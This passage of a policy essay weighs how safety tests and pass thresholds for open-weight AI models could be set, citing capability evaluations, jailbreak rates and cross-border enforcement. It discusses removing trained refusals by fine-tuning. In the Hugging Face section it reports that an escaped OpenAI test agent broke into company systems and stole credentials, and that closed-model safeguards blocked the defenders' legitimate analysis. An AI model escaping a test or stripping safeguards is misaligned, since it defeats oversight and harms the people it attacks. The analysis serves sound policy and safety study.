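Even with these precautions, examiners will have to decide how much doubt to accept. Zhang reports that in February 2026 Anthropic could not confidently rule out Claude Opus 4.6 helping moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction. The company warned that it might soon be difficult or impossible to rule out its next capability threshold. Anthropic could still sell access to the model because it kept control of the weights.

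If the law required proof that no modification could make a model dangerous, no capable open model could pass, because testing cannot supply that proof. An open model could pass if the law required only that a competent team with a stated budget fail to push it past a stated threshold, the kind of test gpt-oss passed. Under that standard, the public would bear the risk that someone later finds a better attack.

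## Where the threshold is set decides which open models pass

The fourth premise of the veto argument is that frontier models score above the capability threshold once examiners have modified them. Whether they do depends on the models, but also on where lawmakers set the threshold and what they compare scores with. A model can pass under one reasonable rule and fail under another with the same test results.

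### Who has to take the test

Thresholds based on training compute or revenue, such as the EU's 10²⁵ operations, determine only which models need testing. Officials can check these figures without running the model, and a university can know in advance that it is exempt.

Training compute is a rough guide to ability. A common estimate is six operations per weight in use per token of training text. Many recent models use only some of their weights for each token. Muse Spark Open, which Meta released in October 2026, has 816 billion weights but uses 42 billion for each token, according to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026). By that estimate, it would reach 10²⁵ operations after training on about 40 trillion tokens. A model that used all 816 billion weights for each token would reach that total after about 2 trillion.

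Distillation makes compute an even weaker guide. Constantin (2026), in *Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier*, describes Meta's small open model Muse Glimmer as distilled. A distilled model benefits from the compute its developer spent on a larger model, so counting only its own training operations understates the compute behind it.

Lawmakers could instead base the testing requirement on a model's capabilities. In *6 months to live for open models* (2026), Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, quotes a press account of a June meeting about the White House's plans. At the meeting, a representative of Reflection AI, an American start-up that had not yet released a model, argued for exempting open models based on their capabilities. Lambert expected the capability threshold for government review to rise over time, but far more slowly for open models than for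 closed ones, because closed models are easier to secure and their developers lobby more effectively. If he is right, open-weight developers would have to submit some models for review even though more capable closed models were exempt.

### Four pass rules

An invented example shows how much the pass rule matters. Suppose evaluators score dangerous ability from 0 to 100, and lawmakers set the limit at 60. A company has finished a model and could sell it as a closed service or release its weights. The model scores 75 without safeguards and 40 when tested through the closed service with every safeguard running. When evaluators modify the weights as a capable misuser might, it scores 78. The best model already available for download scores 72 after similar modification.

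| Pass rule | Closed release | Open release |
|---|---|---|
| Raw capability of 60 or less | 75: fails | 75: fails |
| Capability reachable after safeguards of 60 or less | 40: passes | 78: fails |
| No more than 10 points above the best downloadable model | 32 below: passes | 6 above: passes |
| No more than 10 points above the best downloadable model, and never above 90 | 40: passes | 78: passes |

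A limit on raw capability treats open-weight and closed releases alike. It is the easiest limit to apply because examiners don't have to judge how well a filter works. But it keeps useful models above the limit from everyone, however well a company protects them.

A limit on raw capability set at Meta's own "high risk" level would have kept the first Muse Spark, a closed model, out of the Meta AI assistant in April. According to Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, evaluators rated the model "high risk" because they could not rule out that, without safeguards, it would help someone cause serious chemical or biological harm. Meta then trained it to refuse dangerous requests and added systems to detect persistent misuse and monitor suspicious users over longer periods. The company rated the remaining risk "moderate or lower" and put the model into the assistant.

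A limit on what users can reach after safeguards would have let it in. This is also the rule that produces the result critics fear, because the closed version in the invented example passes and the open version fails. For that model, any limit from 40 up to just below 78 would separate the two. Below 40 both releases would fail, and at 78 or above both would pass. In general, the rule stops only the open release when

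score behind closed safeguards ≤ limit < score after modification

Better filters on closed services widen this range by lowering the first score, while better tamper resistance narrows it by lowering the last score. A legislator who wants open and closed models treated more equally therefore has a reason to fund research on tamper resistance, even without changing the limit.

Many companies' own policies, which Zhang describes as a series of if-then commitments, have more than one threshold. Above a lower threshold, a company might give access only to verified users, and above a higher one it might not release the model publicly at all, as Anthropic decided for Mythos because of its hacking ability. If a law copied this arrangement, the lower threshold would already rule out an open release, because a company cannot publish weights for verified users only and expect that no one else will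 get them.

### How firm is the closed model's score?

The closed model's score of 40 depends on how well its safeguards work. Meta tested Muse Spark against an AI attacker that adapted its requests over several turns of conversation. The attacker got prohibited answers from Muse Spark 44.6 percent of the time, compared with 37.6 percent for GPT-5.4 and 31.7 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. These figures cover all content that Meta's policy prohibits, so they don't show how often someone could get help with a weapon. On requests for help with cyber misuse, attackers succeeded against Muse Spark only 9 percent of the time.

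Lambert argues that people have greatly exaggerated the contrast between unsafe open weights and safe closed services. He points out that outsiders gained unauthorised access to Mythos while Anthropic was still limiting it to a small private trial. He also thinks jailbreaks spread dangerous abilities much faster than the complex fine-tuning of a model with more than a trillion weights. He accepts that a closed service should in principle be easier to secure, but says nobody has demonstrated this yet.

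This is a good reason to test the closed model against an equally determined attacker. If skilled jailbreakers could raise its score from 40 to 65 in the invented example, the closed release would fail too. But the model's operator could block the jailbreak and ask for another test. When an outside team found a handful of working jailbreaks in Muse Spark, Meta fixed most of them in its assistant before launch.

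### Risk compared with what people can already download

The third rule limits marginal risk, the risk a release adds beyond that already posed by existing models and tools. OpenAI relied partly on this reasoning when it released gpt-oss. The rule suits open-weight models because blocking a release accomplishes little if a misuser can already download something almost as capable.

Zhang warns that such comparisons need a shared baseline, which is often difficult to establish. Evaluators have to put as much effort into modifying the older model as the new one. Suppose they tested the older model in the example only as its developer shipped it, and it scored 65. The new model would appear to add 13 points and fail, although the real difference is 6. Modifying both models makes the first test more expensive, but evaluators can reuse the older model's score until someone publishes a better one.

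The choice of comparison models matters just as much. Riley (2026), in *Meta releases 816B-parameter Muse Spark Open for coding and agent work*, reports Meta's own results on JobBench, a test of work done by AI agents. Muse Spark Open scored 61.8, against 31.1 for Inkling, an American open model from Thinking Machines Lab. If regulators compared it only with American models such as Inkling, it would look like a large advance. But on the coding test Terminal-Bench 2.1, which Meta also reported, Muse Spark Open scored 76.4, behind three Chinese models led by Kimi K3 at 85. These tests measure useful work and cannot show whether a model adds weapons risk, but they do show why a regulator measuring added risk has to count foreign models that people in its own country can download.

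The ranking also varies by skill. Muse Spark Open beat every competitor Meta listed, including the Chinese ones, on MCP-Atlas, which tests whether a model can choose and use the right software tools. A single figure for "the best downloadable model" wouldn't show these differences. Regulators would have to set a separate baseline for each danger and decide whether a better result on one could make up for a worse result on another.

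A marginal rule also makes the result depend on the order of releases. Suppose a second company has a model that scores 84. If it applies today, its model is 12 points above the best downloadable one and fails. If it waits until the first company has published the model that scores 78, the margin falls to 6 and its model passes, even though it is no safer.

### The ratchet

Small steps add up. Suppose that, in the same example, every new open model adds 6 points to the last one.

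| Release | Score after modification | Margin over the previous best | Marginal limit of 10 | Marginal limit of 10 with a cap of 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 78 | 6 | Passes | Passes |
| Second | 84 | 6 | Passes | Passes |
| Third | 90 | 6 | Passes | Passes |
| Fourth | 96 | 6 | Passes | Fails |

No release fails the marginal limit alone, because each one raises the baseline for the next. By the fourth release, the public has a model 24 points more dangerous than the best one available at the start. A single release with a 24-point increase would have failed.

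A developer could do this on purpose. To publish a model scoring 96, it could first publish weaker versions at 81 and 90, each within 10 points of the last. A regulator could prevent this by fixing the baseline for a year at a time. Measured from a baseline of 72, the version at 81 adds 9 points and passes, but the version at 90 adds 18 and fails. But the baseline would soon be out of date if developers in other countries kept publishing.

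The ratchet is less alarming if defences improve between releases. Each open model gives software companies a chance to find and repair the flaws it can exploit, so a model that scores 84 next year might enable less harm than one that scores 78 today. But a new vaccine or a check on orders for synthetic DNA takes far longer to introduce than a software patch, so a marginal limit is riskier for biology than for hacking.

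An absolute cap stops the ratchet. In the example, it blocks the third release after the one at 78. But it brings back the second rule at a higher threshold. A closed version of the model that scores 96 could still pass if its safeguards kept users well below 90, while the open version could not. A marginal rule with a cap therefore postpones the veto. If a new open model appeared every four months, the cap would first block a release a year after the one at 78. Whether that is too soon depends on what a score of 90 would mean in the real world and on whether tamper resistance improves by then.

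### Muse Spark against three open models

In April, Meta published a comparison that comes close to a marginal test. It tested the first Muse Spark and three unnamed open models on difficult steps towards a chemical or biological attack. The table gives the highest of the three open scores.

| Test | Muse Spark | Best open model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical threats | 66.7 | 53.3 | 13.4 higher |
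| Biological threats | 50.0 | 56.3 | 6.3 lower |
| Operational execution | 92.0 | 92.0 | None |

Of the open models, the same one scored highest on all three tests. With a marginal limit of 10, Muse Spark would fail on chemical threats and pass on the other two. If a regulator averaged the three differences, Muse Spark would be only about 2 points above that open model and would pass. Averaging would be a poor rule, though, because a lower biology score does not make a model less useful to someone making a nerve agent.

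Meta tested Muse Spark as it stood, so these are not worst-case scores. It also based its "high risk" rating on a much larger set of tests and did not rate the open models. Still, by April an open model did about as well on two of these tests as a closed model that its developer considered high risk without safeguards. That is fairly strong evidence that the fourth premise already holds for the best open models in chemistry and biology, at least by Meta's standard.

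The evidence was weaker for cyberattacks. Meta rated Muse Spark's cyber risk "moderate or lower" mainly because of the model's limited abilities. Muse Spark solved 65.4 percent of a set of hacking challenges on the first attempt, compared with 93 percent for Claude Opus 4.6, and it completed none of the attacks in a harder set of simulated scenarios. An open model with the same abilities could pass a cyber test even after evaluators removed its refusals.

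### How far open models trail closed ones

Closed models usually reach a fixed threshold first because they are more capable. If open models trail by six months, an open model six months from now will be roughly as capable as the best closed model today. Zhang cites an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI that open models lag by six months to a year.

OpenAI began treating its closed ChatGPT agent as highly capable in biology in July 2025. With a lag of six to twelve months, an equally capable open model would appear between January and July 2026, which fits Meta's results from April. Anthropic restricted Mythos because of its hacking ability in April 2026, so a comparable open model would appear between October 2026 and April 2027. These dates are rough because each company sets its own threshold and the lag in hacking may differ from the lag in general ability. For example, Kimi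 K3 came close to the best American models on general measures in July but was much further behind on the Chrome hacking tasks.

The lag also helps show how much a mandatory review could set open models back. Suppose the review took 45 days, 50% longer than the White House's voluntary one, and the current lag were four months, which is shorter than the range Zhang cites. If only open models had to wait, the lag would grow from about 120 days to 165, or by more than a third. It would not change if closed models waited just as long.

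While an American developer waited 45 days, a Chinese competitor that didn't have to wait might also overtake it with a better open model. Z.AI released GLM-5.3 just 22 days after Moonshot published K3's weights.

Some of that wait could overlap with work that developers do anyway. According to Riley, Meta released Muse Spark 1.2 as a closed model in August, then gave it more safety training before publishing the weights on 15 October. At least 45 days passed between the two releases. Examiners could have used that time to modify and test version 1.2, then checked the final weights for new abilities.

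A four-month lag would also give examiners time to prepare. They could develop their tests on a closed model, watch how people misuse it, and have a pass mark ready before an open model of similar ability arrives. A 45-day review would fit into those four months with about 75 days to spare. If open models caught up completely, examiners would have to use the model under review to learn what a new level of ability makes possible.

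### Lambert's forecast

On 12 July 2026, Lambert predicted that the government would probably "ban or indefinitely delay" open models meaningfully above roughly the level of GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and GLM-5.2, an open model from Z.AI. He expected this to happen within six months.

He had reason to worry, because the government had just shown it would restrict American closed models by forcing Fable 5 off the market and delaying GPT-5.6. The best open models were Chinese, and American companies were accusing Chinese labs of distillation. He also thought an open model would inevitably match Mythos soon, and that officials would find it hard to abandon habits they had formed out of fear. The ban he feared might start with an executive order covering only Chinese models and government users.

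By mid-November, Lambert's forecast was doing badly, with about two months left to run. Moonshot published K3's weights 15 days after he wrote. In August the White House decided to leave open models out of its voluntary tests, and Z.AI released GLM-5.3. Muse Spark Open followed in October. Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, placed it above GLM-5.2 but behind GLM-5.3 and K3. By his ranking, then, developers had released at least three open models above the level he named, without a ban or an indefinite delay.

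In July Lambert suggested that an American company could ease the pressure by releasing an open model as capable as the Chinese ones, so that the public would stop seeing open weights as a Chinese problem. Meta more or less did so, but its release came ten weeks after the White House's exemption and so cannot explain it. Lambert had also complained that open models lacked a powerful economic champion. Twelve days after that complaint, large companies including Nvidia, Amazon and Meta signed the letter supporting open models. The letter may have influenced the exemption, though nobody in the government has said so publicly.

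A fixed limit at the level Lambert feared would have stopped all three models. Muse Spark Open would have fared much better under a marginal limit, at least in coding, where it was behind models that people already had. If Congress writes a pass rule, the choice between a fixed and a marginal limit will affect open-weight developers more than the length of the review.

### Meta publishes one model and keeps another

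In October, when the United States had no mandatory test, Meta chose to keep its most advanced models closed. It launched those models, Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full, on 12 October. Three days later it published the weights of Muse Spark Open, according to The Straits Times' *Meta unveils new ‘open’ AI model to rival Chinese competition*. Lambert put Muse Wonder just behind Anthropic's Opus 5.5 on standard benchmarks and about level with the best models from OpenAI and Google.

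Alexandr Wang, Meta's head of AI, said the company generally keeps its most advanced technology closed for security and performance reasons, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by TechCentral.ie. He still expected open models to dominate the industry and wanted the United States to remain the centre of their development.

He did not say how much each reason mattered, and Meta also has money at stake. When it launched the first Muse Spark in April without publishing the weights, The Decoder's *Meta's Muse Spark is its first frontier model* observed that the company's enormous spending on AI had to start paying off. Constantin reports that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, has committed hundreds of billions of dollars to infrastructure. A company in that position might keep its best model closed even if the model were harmless.

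Meta has been more specific about the safety of Muse Spark Open, the model it did publish. It says the model met the release thresholds in Meta's own safety framework, which covers the most severe risks, and that results showed "strong safeguards across risk categories measured". It published detailed results in the model card, a document that accompanies the weights, and promised a full evaluation report. Lambert quotes the model card's claim that the extra training makes the model "more robust against misuse as a standalone model without system guardrails". He estimates that this training lowered the model's score on a general index of AI ability by about one point.

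Meta did not say in the announcement whether its evaluators tried to remove those safeguards before testing. This matters because the first Muse Spark was high risk in chemistry and biology without its safeguards, and Muse Spark Open comes from a later version of it. Meta may have reduced the model's dangerous knowledge, or may have judged the model by what it added beyond other open models. If Meta did neither, the model probably passed because of trained refusals, which are the easiest kind of safeguard to remove. A regulator using the second pass rule would want to know which explanation was correct before allowing the release.

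A mandatory test of open releases would not have affected Muse Wonder, since Meta was not trying to publish its weights. If other American companies also keep their best models closed, a pass mark near the frontier would rarely block their open releases. It would matter more to a company like Moonshot, which published K3's weights.

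## What a refusal achieves when weights cross borders

An American regulator with blocking power could have stopped Meta from publishing Muse Spark Open, but not Moonshot from posting Kimi K3's weights in China. Some defenders of open models conclude that a refusal would bind few people other than law-abiding Americans. Supporters of testing reply that American law can still reach the companies that store the weights and rent out the computers to run them.

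### Testing Kimi K3 before its weights were public

CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) examined K3 while Moonshot still offered it only as a service. They reported their results on 23 July, four days before the weights went online. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes two hacking tests.

The first, ExploitBench from Carnegie Mellon University, is the set of 41 Chrome tasks in which K3 never ran its own code. The model has to turn a known flaw into a working attack, and it earns partial credit for earlier stages, such as reproducing a crash. K3 scored 32 percent, while Z.AI's GLM-5.2, previously the best open model at hacking, scored 24 percent.

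The second test, The Last Ones, is a simulated company network of about 20 machines. A complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. The evaluators gave each model a way into the network and let it work alone. The table shows their results. It also notes that GLM-5.2 never ran its own code on an ExploitBench target, as The Decoder reported in *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

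| Result | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Most cyber-capable US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench tasks in which the model ran its own code, of 41 | 0 | 0 | 20 on average |
| Average step reached in The Last Ones, of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Complete attacks on The Last Ones, of 10 attempts | Not stated | 1 | 6 and 7 for the best models |

The evaluators concluded from K3's one complete attack that the model could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once someone gave it access. But the simulated network had no active defenders, nothing happened when a model set off an alarm, and the designers had deliberately left a route through the network.

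The evaluators called their work preliminary. They ran only some of their usual tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model, and their estimate of K3's overall hacking ability is based only on ExploitBench. They reported nothing about biology and set no pass mark.

They also tested K3 as Moonshot served it. A worst-case test would have required fine-tuning the model, which was possible only if Moonshot handed over the weights or offered a fine-tuning service. A regulator can test a foreign model without its developer's help if the model is on sale, but may have to wait until the weights are published to test a modified version. By then, a refusal can't keep the weights private.

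### What Washington considered doing about K3

American officials objected to K3 mainly on other grounds, accusing Moonshot of distilling it from Anthropic's Fable 5, which Moonshot denied. Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models* (2026) calls the accusation technically weak and quotes Lambert, who thought the timing left Fable 5 little chance to contribute. Anthropic had released Fable 5 37 days before Moonshot unveiled K3.

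According to Just Security, officials considered extending export controls to cover what American companies buy or use from abroad, or declaring a national emergency to restrict dealings in Chinese models. They also considered banning the models from government systems, requiring companies to disclose when they use them, and having intelligence agencies and financial regulators send warning letters. These measures would have put pressure on American users and hosts, but they would not have removed K3's weights from computers in other countries.

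By mid-October the US government had not imposed a general ban on Chinese open-weight models or put their developers on the Entity List, its trade blacklist. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, instead describes a mix of limits on government purchasing, technical defences against distillation, and support for American open models. In September, Congress advanced a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).

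### Who would still get the model

Lambert objects that under an American ban, a bad actor could still very easily use the forbidden model as long as China allowed it. Tony Peng, a reporter who covers AI, makes the same point in a passage MacCarthy quotes. Peng argues that weights spread around the world within minutes, so a ban would stop American companies and researchers while bad actors abroad downloaded the files.

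MacCarthy compares this objection to the argument that if guns are outlawed, only outlaws will have guns. He replies that governments ban guns anyway, and that this makes the public safer. People would need to download a forbidden model from a site like Hugging Face or run it through a cloud company like Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and an American ban can reach all of them. The model would still be available on the dark web, but ordinary companies and users would find it as unattractive as the other goods there.

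K3's size supports MacCarthy's argument. Nvidia's H100, a common data-centre chip, has 80 gigabytes of memory, so just holding the 1.4-terabyte file takes at least 18 of them. Most people who want K3 will therefore rent access, and some of the hosts are American. Nvidia has offered K3 through a trial service since 20 August (NVIDIA, 2026). A ban could quickly close these American services.

But MacCarthy overstates how much anyone depends on American companies. China has its own model-sharing sites and cloud providers, and Moonshot sells access to K3 directly. A group with money could also buy 18 chips, or rent them from a data centre in a third country.

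The United States also has some legal control over foreign data centres, because many use American chips. On 16 November the Commerce Department issued rules to restrict Chinese companies' remote access to advanced American chips, according to Associated Press' *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access* (2026). The rules target companies that train models, which takes far more computing power than running a finished one. To stop people from running K3, officials would have to find out what thousands of small customers do with rented machines. Even large diversions of chips are hard to prevent. Associated Press reports that Megaspeed, a computing company in Singapore, is suspected of diverting advanced Nvidia chips to China despite the existing controls.

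The two sides have different misusers in mind. MacCarthy's argument holds for an impulsive or unskilled person in the United States, who would probably give up if the usual services refused, while Lambert's and Peng's holds for well-funded criminals and foreign governments. Bloomberg's *China’s Hackers Use DeepSeek for Attacks, Researchers Say* (2026) reported that Chinese state-affiliated groups had more than doubled their attacks since they began using AI for routine tasks and writing malware. No American refusal could have kept a Chinese model from these groups, though the timing does not prove that AI caused the increase.

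An invented example shows why both arguments can be right. Suppose 950 novices and 50 capable groups want to misuse a model, and each group would do 100 times as much harm as a novice. A ban that stops 80 percent of the novices and none of the groups reduces the number of misusers by 76 percent but the total harm by only about 13 percent. The ban would do much more good against a danger such as a released virus, where one novice acting alone could do as much harm as a group.

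A ban on hosting would also make it harder for American investigators to follow the remaining misusers, who would be working on private machines or through foreign hosts. An American host can filter requests, keep records and answer a court order.

### When a refusal still buys time

The benefit of refusing an American open model depends on what foreign developers have already published. If the US government had refused Muse Spark Open in October, a misuser could have downloaded K3 or GLM-5.3 instead, both of which Lambert ranked above it. But if Meta had tried to publish the weights of Muse Wonder, its more capable closed model, there might have been no open substitute. A refusal would then have kept the model from misusers in every country until a foreign developer caught up.

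If a country refuses to allow the release of a model because of its hacking abilities, a foreign open-weight model with similar abilities might soon follow. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* describes how the security research firm Irregular tested GLM-5.3. The model completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model, and refused none of the offensive tasks. OpenAI's closed GPT-6 Astra completed 9 of 10 in a separate assessment, though the tests were not identical.

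In Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 came closer to the American models, developing working attacks on software flaws in 12 percent of attempts, compared with 14 percent for Anthropic's restricted Mythos model. Anthropic competes with Z.AI and has campaigned against distillation by Chinese companies, so its figures need independent confirmation. NIST estimated that GLM-5.3 trailed the leading American systems by about four months. A U.S. refusal might therefore delay a dangerous open model by months, which is long enough to patch some software but not to develop and distribute a vaccine.

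### Hugging Face and the model that would not help

A refusal can also take a useful tool away from people defending themselves. In July, Hugging Face discovered an intruder in its systems. The company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the attack began with a malicious dataset that exploited two weaknesses in how Hugging Face processed uploaded data. An AI agent then collected passwords and other credentials and moved through several groups of internal machines over a weekend. The agent turned out to be an OpenAI agent that had escaped from a test.

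The company had more than 17,000 recorded events to sort through and first gave them to leading closed models through their commercial interfaces. The records contained real attack commands and malicious code, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. The security team then ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines and used it to reconstruct the attack, identify the credentials the intruder had accessed, and separate real damage from decoys. This took hours instead of the usual days. Running the model locally also meant that the analysis did not send the attacker's data or the stolen credentials outside the company's systems.

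GLM-5.2 is easier to run than K3. It has 744 billion weights, according to Forkast, so at half a byte each it needs about 372 gigabytes of memory, or five H100 chips. One commenter on the disclosure claimed four of Nvidia's small desktop machines were enough.

Others quickly drew broader lessons from the episode. *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026) quotes David Sacks as saying there was "no reason to limit American models" on tasks that Chinese models handle. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, whose business depends on open models, told Forlini that defenders need the same capabilities as attackers and that open models are the fastest way to supply them. Hugging Face was more careful in its disclosure, which stated that the episode was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models" and advised defenders to have a capable model ready on their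 own machines before an attack.

The incident is good evidence that safeguards on closed models can obstruct a legitimate investigation, but weaker evidence against testing. A closed provider could fix the problem by giving verified security teams a less restricted model, as Anthropic does with Mythos 5, although those teams would then have to send their data outside their own systems. The investigation also didn't require the most dangerous hacking skills, since GLM-5.2, the model Hugging Face used, never got its own code to run in the ExploitBench tests. Refusing the release of a later, more capable open model would still have left Hugging Face with GLM-5.2.

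But a strict enough test could have barred GLM-5.2. CAISI found that its safeguards let it help develop exploits and blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models' safeguards did. If the government had kept the model off the American market for those reasons, the ban would have bound Hugging Face, a law-abiding company that was under attack. In this one case, Lambert's prediction about who would lose access looks right.

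### Whether open models help defenders more than attackers

The companies that signed the July letter make the general claim, in Microsoft's text, that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need models of comparable ability to detect, simulate and respond to attacks.

Amodei considers the opposite at least as likely. In his statement for Anthropic, he worries that a capable model could help someone use widely available materials to quickly turn a pandemic-level virus into a weapon. Defending against such a weapon would take years even in the best case, as Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to develop Covid-19 vaccines, showed.

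Defence against a new virus is known to be slow, but Amodei's worry that an open model could make the attack quick and easy is a forecast.

Open models have helped both defenders and attackers in hacking. Hugging Face used one to investigate an attack, and state-affiliated hackers used one to carry out attacks. Neither case shows which side benefits more across all users. K3's results suggest a problem for the letter's argument, because the networks K3 can attack are small and weakly defended. Their owners are the least likely to have a powerful server and a security team that knows how to use an open model, so openly releasing a better model may help their attackers before it helps them.

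Amodei wants rigorous testing before release to settle such questions. Evaluators can measure how much a model helps with an attack, and could also measure how well it finds and repairs flaws. But whether defenders benefit more than attackers depends on how many defenders use the model, how fast software companies publish patches, and how soon customers install them. An examiner would have to estimate these from evidence outside the test.

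### Testing as the price of entering the American market

Just Security proposes that the United States allow any model, American or Chinese, onto its market if it passes tests for cyber risks, biological weapons and loss of human control. If later testing revealed a flaw, the government could withdraw the model. If the model were open, American hosts would then have to stop serving it and businesses would have to stop using it, but copies would stay in circulation.

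MacCarthy favours the same condition partly as a bargaining tool. He argues that Washington gives away an incentive for China to cooperate by exempting open models from its tests. The strength of that incentive depends on how a developer makes money. Moonshot requires large hosting companies to sign a separate agreement before they sell K3, so losing American hosts could cost it income. Z.AI released GLM-5.2 under the MIT licence, which lets hosts sell the model without paying it, so it would lose American users and prestige but less direct revenue.

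An American developer would have much less choice than a Chinese one. Moonshot could skip the American test, give up American customers and publish everywhere else, but Meta could not lawfully do the same from California if the law covered publication itself.

### What Chinese regulators check

China already screens models before release. According to Just Security, a developer, Chinese or foreign, must submit a model to the Cyberspace Administration of China before offering it to the public there, and must show that it complies with the state's strict controls on information. This review can establish that a model avoids forbidden political topics, but it is no substitute for testing whether the model can help build a weapon or break into a network.

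Just Security answers the objection that China would never accept an American test by noting that American companies must submit to China's. Chinese companies have published many of the world's leading open models under the Chinese rule, so a mandatory filing need not stop open releases.

A newer Chinese proposal could restrict open weights far more. On 16 October, China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the list whose export the state prohibits or restricts. According to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), a company would need a licence to export the weights of a large model that meets any one of three conditions:

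- its developer used at least 10²⁶ computing operations to train it
- it has at least two trillion weights
- it ranks among the world's top ten in public evaluations

No Chinese model was near the first limit, since the largest had used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. Four, including K3, exceeded the second. The third is so loosely worded that a high rank in one narrow category might be enough to meet it. The draft does not cover weights that are already public, so K3 would stay available, but a successor of the same size would need a licence. ChinaTalk points out that this gives companies a reason to publish large models before the rules become final, or to design models just under two trillion weights.

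The ministries also required companies to register exports of the listed technologies immediately, while the draft was still under discussion. It was not yet clear when publishing weights would count as an export. The registration form has a question about exports made without a contract, which ChinaTalk thinks may refer to open releases.

*How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) reports that the restrictions would not cover access through apps, websites and programming interfaces. A Chinese company could therefore sell a closed service abroad without a licence but would need one to publish the same model's weights. It could hardly limit publication to Chinese users, because anyone could copy the weights across the border. If officials never granted licences for open publication, the rule would become the veto on open-weight releases that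 critics fear from safety testing. ChinaTalk attributes the controls on frontier models mainly to the protection of intellectual property, a concern that a developer could not resolve with better safeguards.

The consultation ran until 15 November. If Beijing adopts the draft and refuses many licences, an American refusal would be more effective, because people who want to misuse a model would have fewer foreign ones to turn to. Lambert and Peng assume that Chinese companies will remain free to publish.

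### How close are the United States and China to a shared test?

Amodei, who wants testing to be global, thinks China might agree to limited cooperation against AI-assisted biological weapons because those weapons threaten China too. Lambert, who opposes a ban, also says that only a global agreement could put a ceiling on open models. In July he thought the world was not close to such an agreement.

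The US and Chinese governments have started talking about AI. In September, Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that a new bilateral dialogue would meet by November. On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The two governments had also agreed on a direct channel to warn each other of serious incidents.

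When Trump and President Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety, while Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Bessent said afterwards that the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. He also called Chinese models used in cyberattacks "dangerous" and described the American technological lead as the best defence against them, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In its account of the meeting, China promised more cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reported no major breakthrough.

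Trump and Xi plan to meet again in Miami in mid-December. Analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* doubt how long the good relations can last, given the new chip restrictions and Trump's weaker position since the midterm elections.

Exchanging test methods is a realistic next step and could help the United States and China compare results. A shared test would be much harder, because the governments would have to agree on which dangers to measure, which attacker to assume and what score should block a release, and then enforce refusals against their own companies. Just Security suggests a neutral international agency whose assessments every government would accept. But a worst-case test would require companies to give the agency their unpublished weights, and American and Chinese companies would each have to trust it not to pass them to the other side. A bilateral agreement would also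 not cover companies elsewhere that publish open models, such as France's Mistral.

### Whose open models a national test would stop

Without such an agreement, a national test with blocking power could veto open releases only by developers within the country's legal reach. For a foreign model, failing the test would act as a trade restriction. It could keep the weights off American hosting services and out of American businesses, and would make casual misuse harder. Foreign companies would keep using the model, and so would anyone intent on misusing it who had the money to run it or a foreign host willing to serve it.

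If Congress tested only American models, the rule would be worse for American developers and do less for safety. A company in Ohio that could not get Meta's weights could lawfully use Moonshot's. Testing every model offered in the United States would remove Moonshot's advantage and give foreign developers a reason to take part, but of the two companies, an American examiner could still stop only Meta from publishing.

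## How a rule could test open models and still let them pass

Lawmakers can require a safety test without ruling out open-weight releases. The rule must still have examiners test open models for dangerous abilities, and it must set requirements that open-weight developers can meet. A blanket exemption for open models would leave dangerous ones untested, and no publisher of weights could meet a duty to monitor every user.

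### California's SB 1047

California's legislature tried to write such a rule in 2024. Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 covered models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and cost over $100 million to train. Amendments removed some duties that open-weight developers could not have met. The bill passed in August, but the governor vetoed it in September, according to CalMatters' *SB 1047* (2024).

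The April version of the California Legislature's *SB1047 California Artificial Intelligence* (2024) let a developer claim an exemption if it could "reasonably exclude" the possibility that its model had a hazardous capability or came close to one. The developer had to decide this before training began, allowing for a margin of safety and later modifications. Few developers could rule out so much that early.

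The bill also required developers to be able to shut their models down promptly, and publishers of open weights feared they would have to switch off other people's copies. Zvi, in *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, quotes an amendment that excluded models offered under a standard licence, without case-by-case approval or negotiation. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, the models that open-source developers downloaded would contain no "immutable kill switch". The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), limited the duty to training and to copies the developer controlled. This solved the problem for open-weight developers, who can shut down their own copies.

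Modified copies, which the bill called derivatives, were harder to deal with. According to the law firm Foley (2024), a July version required "reasonable assurance" that a developer would not produce a model or derivative posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Critical harm included mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure.

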